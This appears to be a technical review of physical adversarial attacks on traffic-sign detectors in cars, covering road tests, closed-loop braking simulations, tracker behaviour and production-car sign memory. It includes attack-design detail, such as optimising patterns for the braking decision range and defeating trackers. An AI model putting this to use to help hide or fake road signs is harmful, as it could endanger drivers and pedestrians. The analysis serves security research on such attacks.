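In their road tests, Zhao and colleagues started 25 m from the sign or poster and drove at about 6 and 30 km/h. The car passed the sign or poster on the straight road and turned left at the crossroads.

| Share of frames in which the attack worked | Straight road | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
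| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

These drives show that both attacks can work from a moving car, but they show very little about the effect of speed. Increasing the speed from 6 to 30 km/h lowered three of the rates by 3 or 4 percentage points and raised the fourth by 13. At 30 frames per second, a 25 m drive yields about 450 frames at 6 km/h but only 90 at 30 km/h, so a 3-point drop at the higher speed is about three frames.

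With only two speeds tested, it is also unclear whether success changes steadily with speed or collapses above some limit. Neither speed produces much blur in sunshine. A passenger pointed a phone towards the sign to film it, and turning the phone to follow the sign would have reduced the blur further.

The infrared display's results varied widely between repeated drives, even though nothing was changed on purpose. The researchers drove towards a speed limit sign five times, starting 30 m away and going no faster than 10 km/h. The attack success rate ranged from 23% to 60% against one classifier and from 28% to 64% against another. Because repeated drives differed this much, a 13-point change between two drives is not evidence that speed has an effect.

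The most informative comparison of speeds comes from Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. They shone an infrared lamp through a printed film onto the sign, and recorded a video for each of their patterns while driving past from 30 m. They ran five kinds of attack and scored the frames after cropping:

| Attack | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
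|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign hidden from a detector | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The average success rate fell from 91% to 89% when the speed tripled to 30 km/h, so driving faster offers little protection up to that speed. The attack on stop signs had the largest drop, 12 points, while the hiding attack did better at the higher speed. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to small differences in the car's path and to the tests lasting several hours. They did not test higher speeds, for safety reasons.

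Their stationary tests also matched road geometry unusually closely. They placed the camera where a car in the lane would be, 4 to 9 m before the sign and 1.5 to 2.5 m to its side, at angles of about 10 to 27 degrees. They left out the position at 4 m and 2.5 m because the sign was partly outside the frame. As a baseline, they checked that the system read the sign correctly under the infrared lamp without the film.

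### The ranges compared

The table sets these tests beside the main ones from 2017 and 2018. "Stationary or on foot" covers every test without a moving car.

| Study | Stationary or on foot | Moving car | Unit of success | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, classifiers | 1.5–12.2 m, 0–60° | From 76 m, up to 32 km/h | Positions; every tenth frame | Clean sign, same views |
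| Eykholt and colleagues, detectors | From 9 m | None | Frames | None |
| ShapeShifter | 1.5–12.2 m, 0–60° | From 61 m, 8–24 km/h | Positions; frames | Real sign beside the altered one on the drives |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5–25 m, 0–60° | From 25 m, 6 and 30 km/h | Frames | Clean sign in each band and angle |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 4–9 m, 10–27° | From 30 m, 10 and 30 km/h | Patterns; cropped frames | Sign under plain infrared light |
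| DiffSign | 0–30 m, several angles | None for the results by band | Frames | None by band |
| *The Outline of Deception* | 0.5–1.5 m (A4 prints), 0 and 15° | None | Photographs | Clean prints, same views |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | Several distances, up to 30° | None | Separate trials | People without a patch |
| *The Spectrum Strikes Back* | 5, 10, 15 and 20 m | From 30 m, up to 10 km/h | Frames | Display with its lights off |

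None of these drives went faster than 32 km/h. The two oldest began farthest away, and the newer ones began at 25 or 30 m. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 m from 60 km/h on a dry road. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so from 100 km/h it would be about 56 m. Every frame in the newer drives was therefore captured too close for a car at that speed to stop in time.

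## The same attacks against a simulated car that has to stop

Whether hiding a sign from the detector leads to a traffic violation depends on which frames the detector gets wrong and how the rest of the car's software handles the others. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested this for stop signs by feeding a detector's results on filmed signs into a simulated car that had to track the sign, plan a stop and brake. Researchers call such a test closed-loop because the software's decisions change what the car does next. *AD²* (2026) contrasts it with open-loop evaluation, in which the software processes recordings of a drive it cannot influence. The road tests from 2017 onwards, in which researchers filmed a sign and analysed the frames, were open-loop.

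Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of an earlier attack and a detector. They reproduced the stickers that Eykholt's group had designed for YOLO v2. For YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, they used sign images supplied by Zhao's group. They also reproduced separate versions of FTE, an attack published in 2022, for YOLO v3 and YOLO v5.

The researchers printed the signs at full size and filmed them from the road in nine distance bands: eight that each covered 5 m, and a last one from 5 to 4 m. In each band, they ran the detector on at least 400 frames and measured how often it detected the sign. The simulated car then drove towards a stop sign, and the simulation randomly discarded the car's detections to match the measured rates. For example, if an attack had succeeded in 60% of the filmed frames in a band, the car lost 60% of its detections there.

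The car made 10 runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), the usual speeds on American roads with stop signs. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. None of the five attacks caused a violation in any run, although the most successful had an average per-frame success rate of 71.2%.

### The last point at which braking helps

A car that slows from speed v at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers

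d = v²/2a

This is the minimum braking distance, the distance within which the car can no longer stop in time. Wang and colleagues used 6 m/s² for the hardest braking and 3.4 m/s² for a safe, gentler stop:

| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10.4 m | 18.4 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15.0 m | 26.5 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20.4 m | 36.0 m |

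The paper's own figures of about 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph therefore assume hard braking.

The decision range, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range, runs from the distance at which the detector can first detect the sign down to the minimum braking distance. Only an error in this range can still change whether the car stops in time. The range depends on both the detector and the car. YOLO v5 first detected the clean sign at 35 to 40 m, so at 35 mph its decision range is roughly 40 to 20 m with hard braking, but only 40 to 36 m with gentle braking. YOLO v2 first detected the clean sign at 15 to 20 m, so at 35 mph it has no decision range, even with hard braking.

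### Creating and deleting a track

The simulated car's planner responds to the tracker's output rather than to single detections. The tracker follows the design that Jia and colleagues describe, in which H consecutive detections create a track and R consecutive misses delete it.

Their settings of 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second correspond to 4 and 40 at 20 frames per second. Driving software can delete tracks much sooner. Wang and colleagues took settings of 4 and 6 frames from Baidu Apollo, and 3 and 5 from Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system. At 35 mph and 20 frames per second, the car covers 31 m before a tracker with R = 40 deletes a track, but less than 5 m with R = 6 or R = 5.

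A hiding attack can defeat this kind of tracker by preventing a track from forming, which requires that the detector never finds the sign in H consecutive frames before the car reaches the minimum braking distance. If a track already exists, the attack must hide the sign for R consecutive frames before that distance, which is usually much harder. Jia and colleagues estimated that with R = 60, an attack must succeed in over 98% of frames to erase an object, because a single detection is enough to preserve the track. Even at 98%, if frames are independent, the chance of hiding the object in a given run of 60 frames is only 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

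### What the 71.2% average contains

The 71.2% comes from the stickers designed for YOLO v2. It is the plain average of the rates in all nine bands, including five in which the detector never found the clean sign either:

| Distance | Clean sign missed | Stickered sign missed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | +41.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | +10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | −4.9 |
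| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | −3.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average of nine bands | 66.4% | 71.2% | +4.8 |

A clean stop sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4% by the same measure. YOLO v2 detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one at distances of 10 to 20 m. The stickers increased the share of missed frames only within 10 m of the sign, where a car at 25 mph cannot stop in time even with hard braking.

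The unweighted average also gives the last metre as much weight as each 5 m band. Weighted by length of road, the average is 74.1% for the stickered sign and 72.9% for the clean one, a difference of only about 1 percentage point. The average also depends on where the count starts. The same measurements average 56.8% over 0 to 30 m, the range used in the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues.

The attacks on the other detectors had more effect. YOLO v3 missed the attacked signs in about 53% of frames and the clean sign in 44.5%. YOLO v5 missed the sign in 41.0% of frames with the attack and 26.0% without it. Faster R-CNN detected the clean sign in every frame and missed the attacked sign only between 40 and 45 m.

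These attacks still failed because the detector found the sign often enough to track it shortly before the car reached its minimum braking distance. In the test of Zhao's stickers on YOLO v3 at 30 mph, the car had to start braking about 15 m from the sign. Between 20 and 15 m, the car recorded about seven frames at 20 frames per second, and the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames. That is normally enough detections to create a track, and far too many for the tracker to delete an existing one.

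### How often each image size occurs

Wang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the image sizes for which earlier attackers had optimised their patterns. By the pinhole formula, a sign of width L is s pixels wide at a distance of D = fL/s. A car that starts D₀ from the sign and drives at a constant speed v, recording η frames per second, has covered vF/η after F frames. Setting this equal to D₀ − D gives

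F = (η/v)(D₀ − fL/s)

This is the number of frames recorded by the time the sign has grown to size s. The number of frames per pixel of growth is its derivative:

dF/ds = ηfL/(vs²)

The other quantities stay constant during the approach, so the share of frames at size s within a chosen set of sizes is 1/s² divided by the sum of 1/s² over the set. Image sizes from 30 simulated drives at 25 mph roughly followed this curve.

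Earlier attacks sampled sign sizes uniformly. For a sign that grows from 30 to 150 pixels, only 25% of the samples are then below 60 pixels, but on a real approach the sign is that small in about 63% of frames. Uniform sampling therefore optimises the attack mostly for close views, which make up a small part of the drive and often come too late to matter.

The derivation assumes constant speed. A braking car records more frames per metre, but by the time it brakes, the software has already decided to stop the car.

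### An attack designed for the decision range

The redesigned attack, SysAdv, draws image sizes from the 1/s² distribution and limits them to an estimate of the decision range. Wang and colleagues applied both changes to three of the earlier attacks. The original versions had caused no violations in the six combinations of detector and speed listed below. The redesigned versions caused these:

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
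|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 100% | Left out | Left out |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | Left out |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The 1/s² distribution alone would have raised it by 20 points, and the limited range alone by 28. The 10% rate for YOLO v5 at 25 mph is one violation in 10 runs, and it occurred only with an extra smoothness penalty on the pattern.

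For YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the miss rate in the decision range explains the change much better than the overall average does. Between 35 and 20 m, the detector missed the clean sign in 20% of frames, the sign with the original attack in 53% and the sign with the redesigned attack in 98%. The difference between the attacks was largest in the last 5 m before the car had to brake, where the miss rate was 12% with the original attack and 93% with the redesigned one.

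The redesigned attack mainly works by preventing a track from forming. At 30 mph, YOLO v5 detected the redesigned sign in 52.8% of frames between 20 and 15 m. If detections are independent across frames and the car records seven or eight frames over that distance, the chance of getting the four consecutive detections needed to form a track is about 20%. The car should therefore fail to track the sign in time in about 80% of runs, which matches the simulation.

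This also explains why the redesigned attack worked better at higher speeds. A faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks small and these patterns hide it more reliably. At 25 mph, the car could still stop if it detected the sign 12 m away, and YOLO v5 found the sign in 96% of frames between 10 and 15 m.

Optimising an attack for more distances can make it less dangerous. In a purely simulated test on YOLO v2, Wang and colleagues compared a pattern optimised for image widths of 30 to 100 pixels with one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. The average success rate from 4 to 35 m was 70.5% for the narrow-range pattern and 51.9% for the wide-range one. The wide-range pattern hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 m, but in at most 1% between 10 and 20 m, where the narrow-range pattern reached 68 to 81%. A test that uses a pattern optimised for every distance may therefore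 miss a weakness that an attacker could exploit by targeting the decision range.

### Other braking and tracker settings

Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two rates of braking:

| Tracker setting (H, R) | Original attack, hard braking | Redesigned, hard braking | Original attack, gentle braking | Redesigned, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
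| Apollo (4, 6) | 0% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI (3, 5) | 0% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Research setting (4, 40) | 0% | 100% | About 40% | 100% |

The redesigned attack worked with all six settings. The tracker rarely formed a track under this attack, so how long it would have kept one made little difference.

The original attack did cause violations when the car braked gently, so the finding that earlier attacks were harmless depends on hard braking. But the attack may not have caused all of these violations. According to the formula, a car braking at 3.4 m/s² has to start 36 m from the sign. YOLO v5 detected the clean sign in only 25% of frames between 40 and 35 m, and in none beyond 40 m. The chance of four consecutive detections before the 36 m point is below 1%, so a car obeying the formula would usually overrun a clean sign too. The paper reports no gentle-braking runs with a clean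 sign. But the car stopped in time in many of the attacked runs, so it must have needed less room than the formula gives.

The earlier attacks were already harmful for some kinds of object. Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesign raised this to 82%.

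### Limits of the simulation

Ten runs per setting leave a wide margin of error. An attack with a true violation rate of 20% would still cause no violations in 10 runs about 11% of the time. The independent-frame calculation predicts a rate of about 20% for the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with hard braking, where the simulation recorded no violations. A difference between no violations and 10 out of 10 is convincing, but one violation in 10 runs is weak evidence of any effect.

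Dropping detections independently also ignores how real misses cluster. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will often miss it in the next. If a detector misses 30% of frames independently, the chance that it misses six given frames in a row is 0.07%. If the misses instead come in blocks of six or more, each block deletes a track in Apollo. Clustering can also help the car, because a short run of detections is enough to create a track. The simulation may therefore overstate or understate the danger, even if every average rate is correct.

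The filming left out most of the effect of speed on the image. Covering 5 m in 400 frames at 30 frames per second takes 13 seconds, so the camera moved slower than walking pace. The simulated car drove at up to 35 mph, but its detection rates came from footage with almost no motion blur.

The results for clean signs are also inconsistent. The first set of results lists no violations with a clean sign for any detector at any speed. Yet YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 m, so at 35 mph it could not have detected the sign before the car came within its minimum braking distance. Wang and colleagues evaluated the redesigned attack only in settings where the clean sign caused no violations, which excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The evidence that earlier attacks failed is therefore most reliable for YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which detected clean signs from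 far enough away for the car to stop at all three speeds.

The detectors are old by 2026 standards, and the redesigned attack used full knowledge of each model it targeted. Wang and colleagues did not test this attack on Faster R-CNN, the only one of the four detectors that found the clean sign at every distance. Some production cars also keep detected signs in memory for longer than their tracker does.

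### Other closed-loop tests

Closed-loop tests are rare. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) started from 9,748 search results and found only 21 papers highly relevant to attacks that make the whole vehicle fail.

An earlier simulation by Shen and colleagues found the opposite effect of speed. They tested ShapeShifter and the attacks by Eykholt's and Zhao's groups at 10 to 30 mph, with a tracker that needed 4 frames to create a track and 40 to delete it. Only ShapeShifter caused violations, and only at 10 mph. At 30 mph, it hid the sign in every frame within 10 m, but the car always stopped.

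ShapeShifter worked best close to the sign, after the tracker had already created a track, so it had to make the tracker delete that track. At 10 mph, the car travels 9 m in 40 frames and needs at least 3 m to stop with the gentle braking used in this test, so hiding the sign from 12 m to 3 m is enough. At 30 mph, it travels 27 m in 40 frames and needs at least 26.5 m to stop, so the attack would have to begin about 53 m away. Slow driving therefore favours attacks that delete a track at close range, while fast driving favours those that prevent one from forming at long range, so a test at a single speed could miss either kind.

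A more recent study also found that the redesigned attack becomes more dangerous at higher speeds, but its results differ on where the attack works. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested SysAdv on a small version of YOLO while developing a defence. In their simulator, the car began to stop once the detector found the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at all speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. With the attack and no defence, it missed more stops as its speed increased. At 40 km/h, it missed over half, even after the researchers adjusted the pattern's brightness towards that of its surroundings, which weakens the attack.

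Outdoors, however, their printed pattern had no effect between 20 and 12 m. It hid the sign in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 m, in all frames from 8 to 4 m, and in 46% within 4 m. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of effect beyond 12 m to the camera capturing too little of the pattern's detail. At 40 km/h and the simulator's 20 frames per second, a car records about 14 frames between 20 and 12 m, and it can brake hard to a stop in only 10 m. If the pattern had performed in the simulator as it did outdoors, the car would have detected the sign in time and stopped. The pattern must have worked from farther away in the simulator than it did in print, so the simulated missed stops may overstate the danger on a real road.

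Software that acts on single detections has less protection than software with a tracker. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car travelled at 85 km/h and braked once it detected a stop sign with enough confidence. It stopped for the clean sign but drove past the attacked one. At that speed, a car needs 46 m to stop even when braking hard, so the detector had to detect the sign from much farther away than in the other tests.

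An attacker can also target the tracker directly. Jia and colleagues made a detector report an object's box slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker treated the shift as movement and predicted that the object would keep moving that way. When the detector reported the correct box again, the box no longer matched the track. In digital tests on 20 driving videos, altering three consecutive frames worked almost every time, while attacks that only hid the object worked at most 25% of the time. *ControlLoc* (2024) achieved a similar effect with a physical patch. It reports a success rate of 77.5% in outdoor tests with real vehicles, and an average of 81.3% in simulation, where the goal was to cause a collision or a needless emergency stop. The protection a tracker gave against the older stop sign attacks therefore does not extend to attacks aimed at the tracker itself.

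An appearing attack may need to fool the detector in only a few frames, because the tracker has to create a track for the false sign rather than delete a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports closed-loop tests in which DiffSign's false stop sign made the car stop in every trial. The earlier appearing attacks never made it stop, although Zhao's poster had fooled its target detector at close range. An appearing attack with a high success rate per frame may therefore have no effect on the car.

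Parts of the software beyond the tracker can also block an attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches in a simulated city to make three publicly available driving systems stop or steer wrongly. Some patches misled the machine-learning model, but the steering controller or a rule based on GPS position overrode its output. Attacks that made the car stop often worked across systems, while steering attacks had to be adapted more to each one.

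Researchers have also begun to run such tests on physical vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' results as a reason to do so. In *RACF* (2026), a test vehicle made 10 runs per setting with two stop signs in each. An adversarial patch covered the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds around the time the vehicle had to brake. The researchers counted late braking as a failure even if the vehicle eventually stopped.

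## Tests on production cars that remember signs

Researchers choose the tracker in a simulated car, but outsiders cannot inspect a production car's software. In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues printed attacked signs and drove four production cars past them. The cars came from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To keep the manufacturers anonymous, the researchers labelled the cars C1 to C4 and did not disclose which model they left out. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

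The researchers tested three hiding attacks: the stickers from Eykholt's group, those from Zhao's group, and FTE. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original teams. An attacker cannot inspect a production car's software, so the researchers optimised each pattern against a detector they could inspect and relied on it also working against the car. They made one version of each attack using YOLO v5 and another using Faster R-CNN. The original papers had reported transfer success rates between models of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%.

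The drives took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with the signs positioned as US traffic law requires. Each run started about 50 m from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise a clean sign. The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), the car park's speed limit. The researchers ran every combination of car, sign and pattern three times, making 90 runs with attacked signs and 15 with clean ones.

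### Two patterns that worked on one car

The cars displayed the correct sign in all 15 clean runs. The table gives the number of runs in which each attack prevented this.

| Attack | Designed on | Stop sign, C1 | Stop sign, C2 | Speed limit sign, C2, C3 and C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's stickers | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Eykholt's stickers | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
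| Zhao's stickers | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao's stickers | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

The attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 approaches (6.67%), but this overall rate poorly describes the risk to any one car. Two of the six stop sign patterns worked on C2 every time, so an attacker who rented a C2 could try all six and use those two. The same car read the attacked speed limit signs correctly. FTE had the highest transfer rate in its original paper, which also reported a success against a production car, but it failed in all 30 runs here.

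Three failures in three runs do not rule out a serious weakness, because a print that works on half of all approaches would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues note that earlier tests on production cars made only one attempt per attack. They could not calculate the statistical significance of individual results, because each combination of print and car either succeeded in every run or failed in every run. This consistency suggests that success depended mostly on the match between a particular print and a particular car, and little on chance differences between runs.

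The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of the five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four. Different models from one manufacturer may well use different cameras and software.

### How the cars remember a sign

After detecting a speed limit sign, C2, C3 and C4 display the new limit only when the car is halfway past the sign, where the limit begins to apply. C2 displays a stop sign once it has detected one and keeps displaying it until the car has passed the sign. In both cases, the software has to store the detection for a while.

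To find out how long, Wang and colleagues ran this test:

1. They parked the car and held up a sign at the roadside ahead of it for 1 or 3 seconds.
2. They hid the sign and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
3. They drove the car past the place where the sign had been and watched the display.

C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after a minute. The stop sign disappeared from C2's display only when the car passed the spot where the sign had been, and the speed limits appeared at that point. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the car clears the stored sign at a particular location instead of after a set time. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about 3 seconds of last detecting it.

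C1 remembered nothing in 18 trials. It may still have a shorter memory, since the shortest wait was 20 seconds.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason why so few attacks worked, but their results make this hard to judge. C1 resisted all six stop sign patterns even though it showed no sign of a long memory, and both successful patterns worked on C2, which does have a long memory. Poor transfer from the research detectors to the cars' software could explain most of the failures without any memory. Separating the two explanations would require the detector's output for each frame, but researchers can see only what a production car shows on its display.

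### One failure is enough to stop a hiding attack

Suppose a car has ten separate chances to store a sign during an approach, and a hiding attack has a 90% chance of success at each one. If the car detects the sign at any of the ten, it will remember it. The attack therefore has to work every time. If the ten moments are independent, the chance of that is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

The attack works at 90% of moments but succeeds in only 35% of approaches. To succeed in 90% of approaches, it would have to work at about 99% of moments.

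An appearing attack has the opposite advantage, because the car needs to store the false sign only once. If the attack has just a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that researchers can calculate from ordinary video tests. Let d be the distance at which the system first detects a clean sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time the system needs to store a detection. The number of chances to store the sign is then

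m = d/(vt)

The researchers divide d into n distance bands and measure the attack success rate per frame in each, f₁ to fₙ. The measures for a whole approach are

hiding: (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

appearing: 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

The exponent m/n is the number of chances in each band. With ten bands and ten chances, it equals 1, and the formulas reduce to the examples above. If both attacks have the same success rate in each band, the appearing attack succeeds at least as often as the hiding attack over the whole approach. With a 50% success rate in every band and five chances, the hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and the appearing attack in 97%.

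The hiding measure also corrects the fault that gave even a clean stop sign a high average "attack success rate" against YOLO v2. Distances at which the detector never finds the sign have a rate of 100%, so multiplying by them cannot raise the score. The clean sign scores zero because YOLO v2 never missed it within 10 m.

### What memory does to the published success rates

Wang and colleagues applied the hiding measure to the three attacks, each against the research detector it was designed for. They did not know t for any car, so they averaged the results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

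| Distance | Eykholt's stickers, YOLO v2 | Zhao's stickers, YOLO v3 | FTE, YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over bands | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

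Against six detectors that the attacks were not designed for, the average success rate fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% per approach. The per-approach figure is closer to the 6.67% measured on the production cars, but two low numbers being close is weak support for the formula, especially since the cars were driven far more slowly than it assumed.

Zhao's hiding attack works in more frames than the appearing attack, but it is less likely to succeed over a whole approach if the car remembers signs. On the detector they were designed for, the hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames and the appearing attack in 29.1%, while their estimated success rates per approach are 45.1% and 87.6%. Memory also makes it less useful to nest one pattern inside another so that a poster works from both near and far. When Wang and colleagues added a nested pattern to an appearing attack, its average success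 over 25 m rose from 67.6% to 82.8% of frames. Its estimated success per approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster already worked in every frame between 5 and 10 m.

The success rates in the table depend as much on the particular printed sign as on the attack used. Zhao's stickers hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 99.2% of frames at 15 to 20 m in these tests. In the 2023 study with the simulated car, which used images supplied by Zhao's group, the same detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames over that distance.

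A more basic weakness is that the formula treats the success rate per frame as the chance of success over a whole storage time t. This is correct if the car stores a sign after detecting it in one frame. If the car needs a second of steady detections, an attack that hides the sign in half the frames will almost always prevent storage, but the formula gives it only a 50% chance. In that case, the formula underestimates the success of the hiding attack and overestimates that of the appearing attack. The memory test showed that one second of exposure is enough, but nobody outside the manufacturers knows whether a tenth of a second would be.

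The measures also count detections that come too late for the car to stop. C2 passes the test if it shows the stop sign at any point before the car reaches it. A car braking hard from 5 mph stops in under half a metre, so a late display hardly matters, but from 30 mph it needs 15 m. With t set to 1 second, the formula gives Zhao's stickers a 70% chance of hiding the sign over the full 30 m at 30 mph, but over 99% if only detections more than 15 m from the sign count. In some of the runs in which the production cars "resisted" an attack, the attack could also have delayed recognition by many metres. Recording the distance at which the display changed would have revealed this.

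An appearing attack that succeeds late can be just as useless. If the detector recognises a false sign only from nearby, as it did with Zhao's poster in the closed-loop tests, the sign may still appear on the dashboard, but too late for the car to act on it.

### Correlation between frames

The results at the ten moments are unlikely to be independent, because the sunlight, print and detector stay the same throughout the approach. If a lasting condition determines whether the attack works, the attack will tend to succeed at all ten moments or fail at several.

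At the extreme, the ten moments always have the same outcome. The hiding attack then succeeds in 90% of approaches instead of 35%. For a case in between, suppose the light favours the attack on 80% of approaches, when it works at 99% of moments, and that it works at only 54% of moments on the rest. The average is still 90% of moments. The success rate per approach is

0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54¹⁰ = 0.72

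The same success rate per moment can therefore mean success in 35%, 72% or 90% of approaches, depending on how the failures cluster. Clustering helps hiding attacks because their failures are concentrated in fewer approaches. It hurts appearing attacks because their successes are also concentrated in fewer approaches. As clustering increases, an appearing attack with a 10% chance per moment falls from succeeding in 65% of approaches towards 10%.

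However strongly its results at different moments are correlated, a hiding attack cannot succeed at every moment more often than it succeeds at its weakest one. If FTE's 3.1% success rate between 15 and 20 m is its chance at one of the moments that matter, its chance of succeeding at all of them is at most 3.1%. Testers can avoid assuming anything about correlation by counting whole approaches, as Wang and colleagues did with the production cars, but they need many more than three drives.

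### Slow tests favour the car against hiding attacks

Speed affects the number of chances in the formula, because a slower car has more time to detect the sign at least once before reaching it. The table shows the formula's results for a 50 m approach with a storage time of 1 second, assuming that a hiding attack works at 90% of moments and an appearing attack at 10%.

| Speed | Chances to store the sign | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
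|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph (8 km/h) | 22.4 | 9% | 91% |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 4.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 3.2 | 71% | 29% |

The real differences are probably smaller, because views only 2 m apart at 5 mph are strongly correlated, but their direction still matters for interpreting the production-car results. Wang and colleagues ran all their tests at 5 mph, the speed at which a hiding attack has to keep working for longest. Some patterns that failed in the car park might succeed on a road with a 35 mph limit, even if they fool the detector no more often at any given distance.

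The same reasoning makes the two successes against C2 more worrying. If a car has 22 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack needs about a 97% probability of working at each one to succeed on half of all approaches. These two patterns succeeded on all six. Either C2's detector is unusually vulnerable or C2 needs much more than one view to store a sign.

### Later tests on real vehicles

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested appearing attacks on two production cars, and the result matched the memory model's prediction. The researchers drove the cars past DiffSign posters on a sunny afternoon. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters both directly ahead of the car and off to the side, and made ten passes for each scenario while an observer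 in the back seat watched the displays. Overall, the cars showed the false sign on 97% of passes.

Between passes, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that a false sign stored on one pass could not count as a success on the next. They did not drive past harmless posters for comparison, but a car is unlikely to display a 5 km/h limit by accident that often.

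They also used the memory effect to argue that the false stop sign, which worked in 47.8% of frames at night, could reach 100% success against a production car. This follows from the formula if the poster works reliably in at least one distance band, but they tested the cars only in daylight, so this is still a prediction. The high success rate in daylight may be due as much to DiffSign's good transfer between detectors as to memory. Comparing cars with and without memory would help separate the two.

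The paper gives no driving speed for these passes, and Wang and colleagues used a single speed, so neither study shows how speed affects a production car. The experiments that compare speeds used research software. Zimmer and colleagues optimised their infrared attacks for motion blur, viewing angles of up to 35 degrees and signs as small as 18 pixels across, and the attacks lost little of their effect between 10 and 30 km/h. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 0.75 m sign appears 18 pixels across at 83 m, so the patterns were designed for much longer distances than the 30 m of the drives. In a separate indoor test, nine of ten patterns also worked through a second camera, of a kind used in autonomous driving products. This is good evidence that the attack works through real optics, but not that it would work against a carmaker's detector or sign memory.

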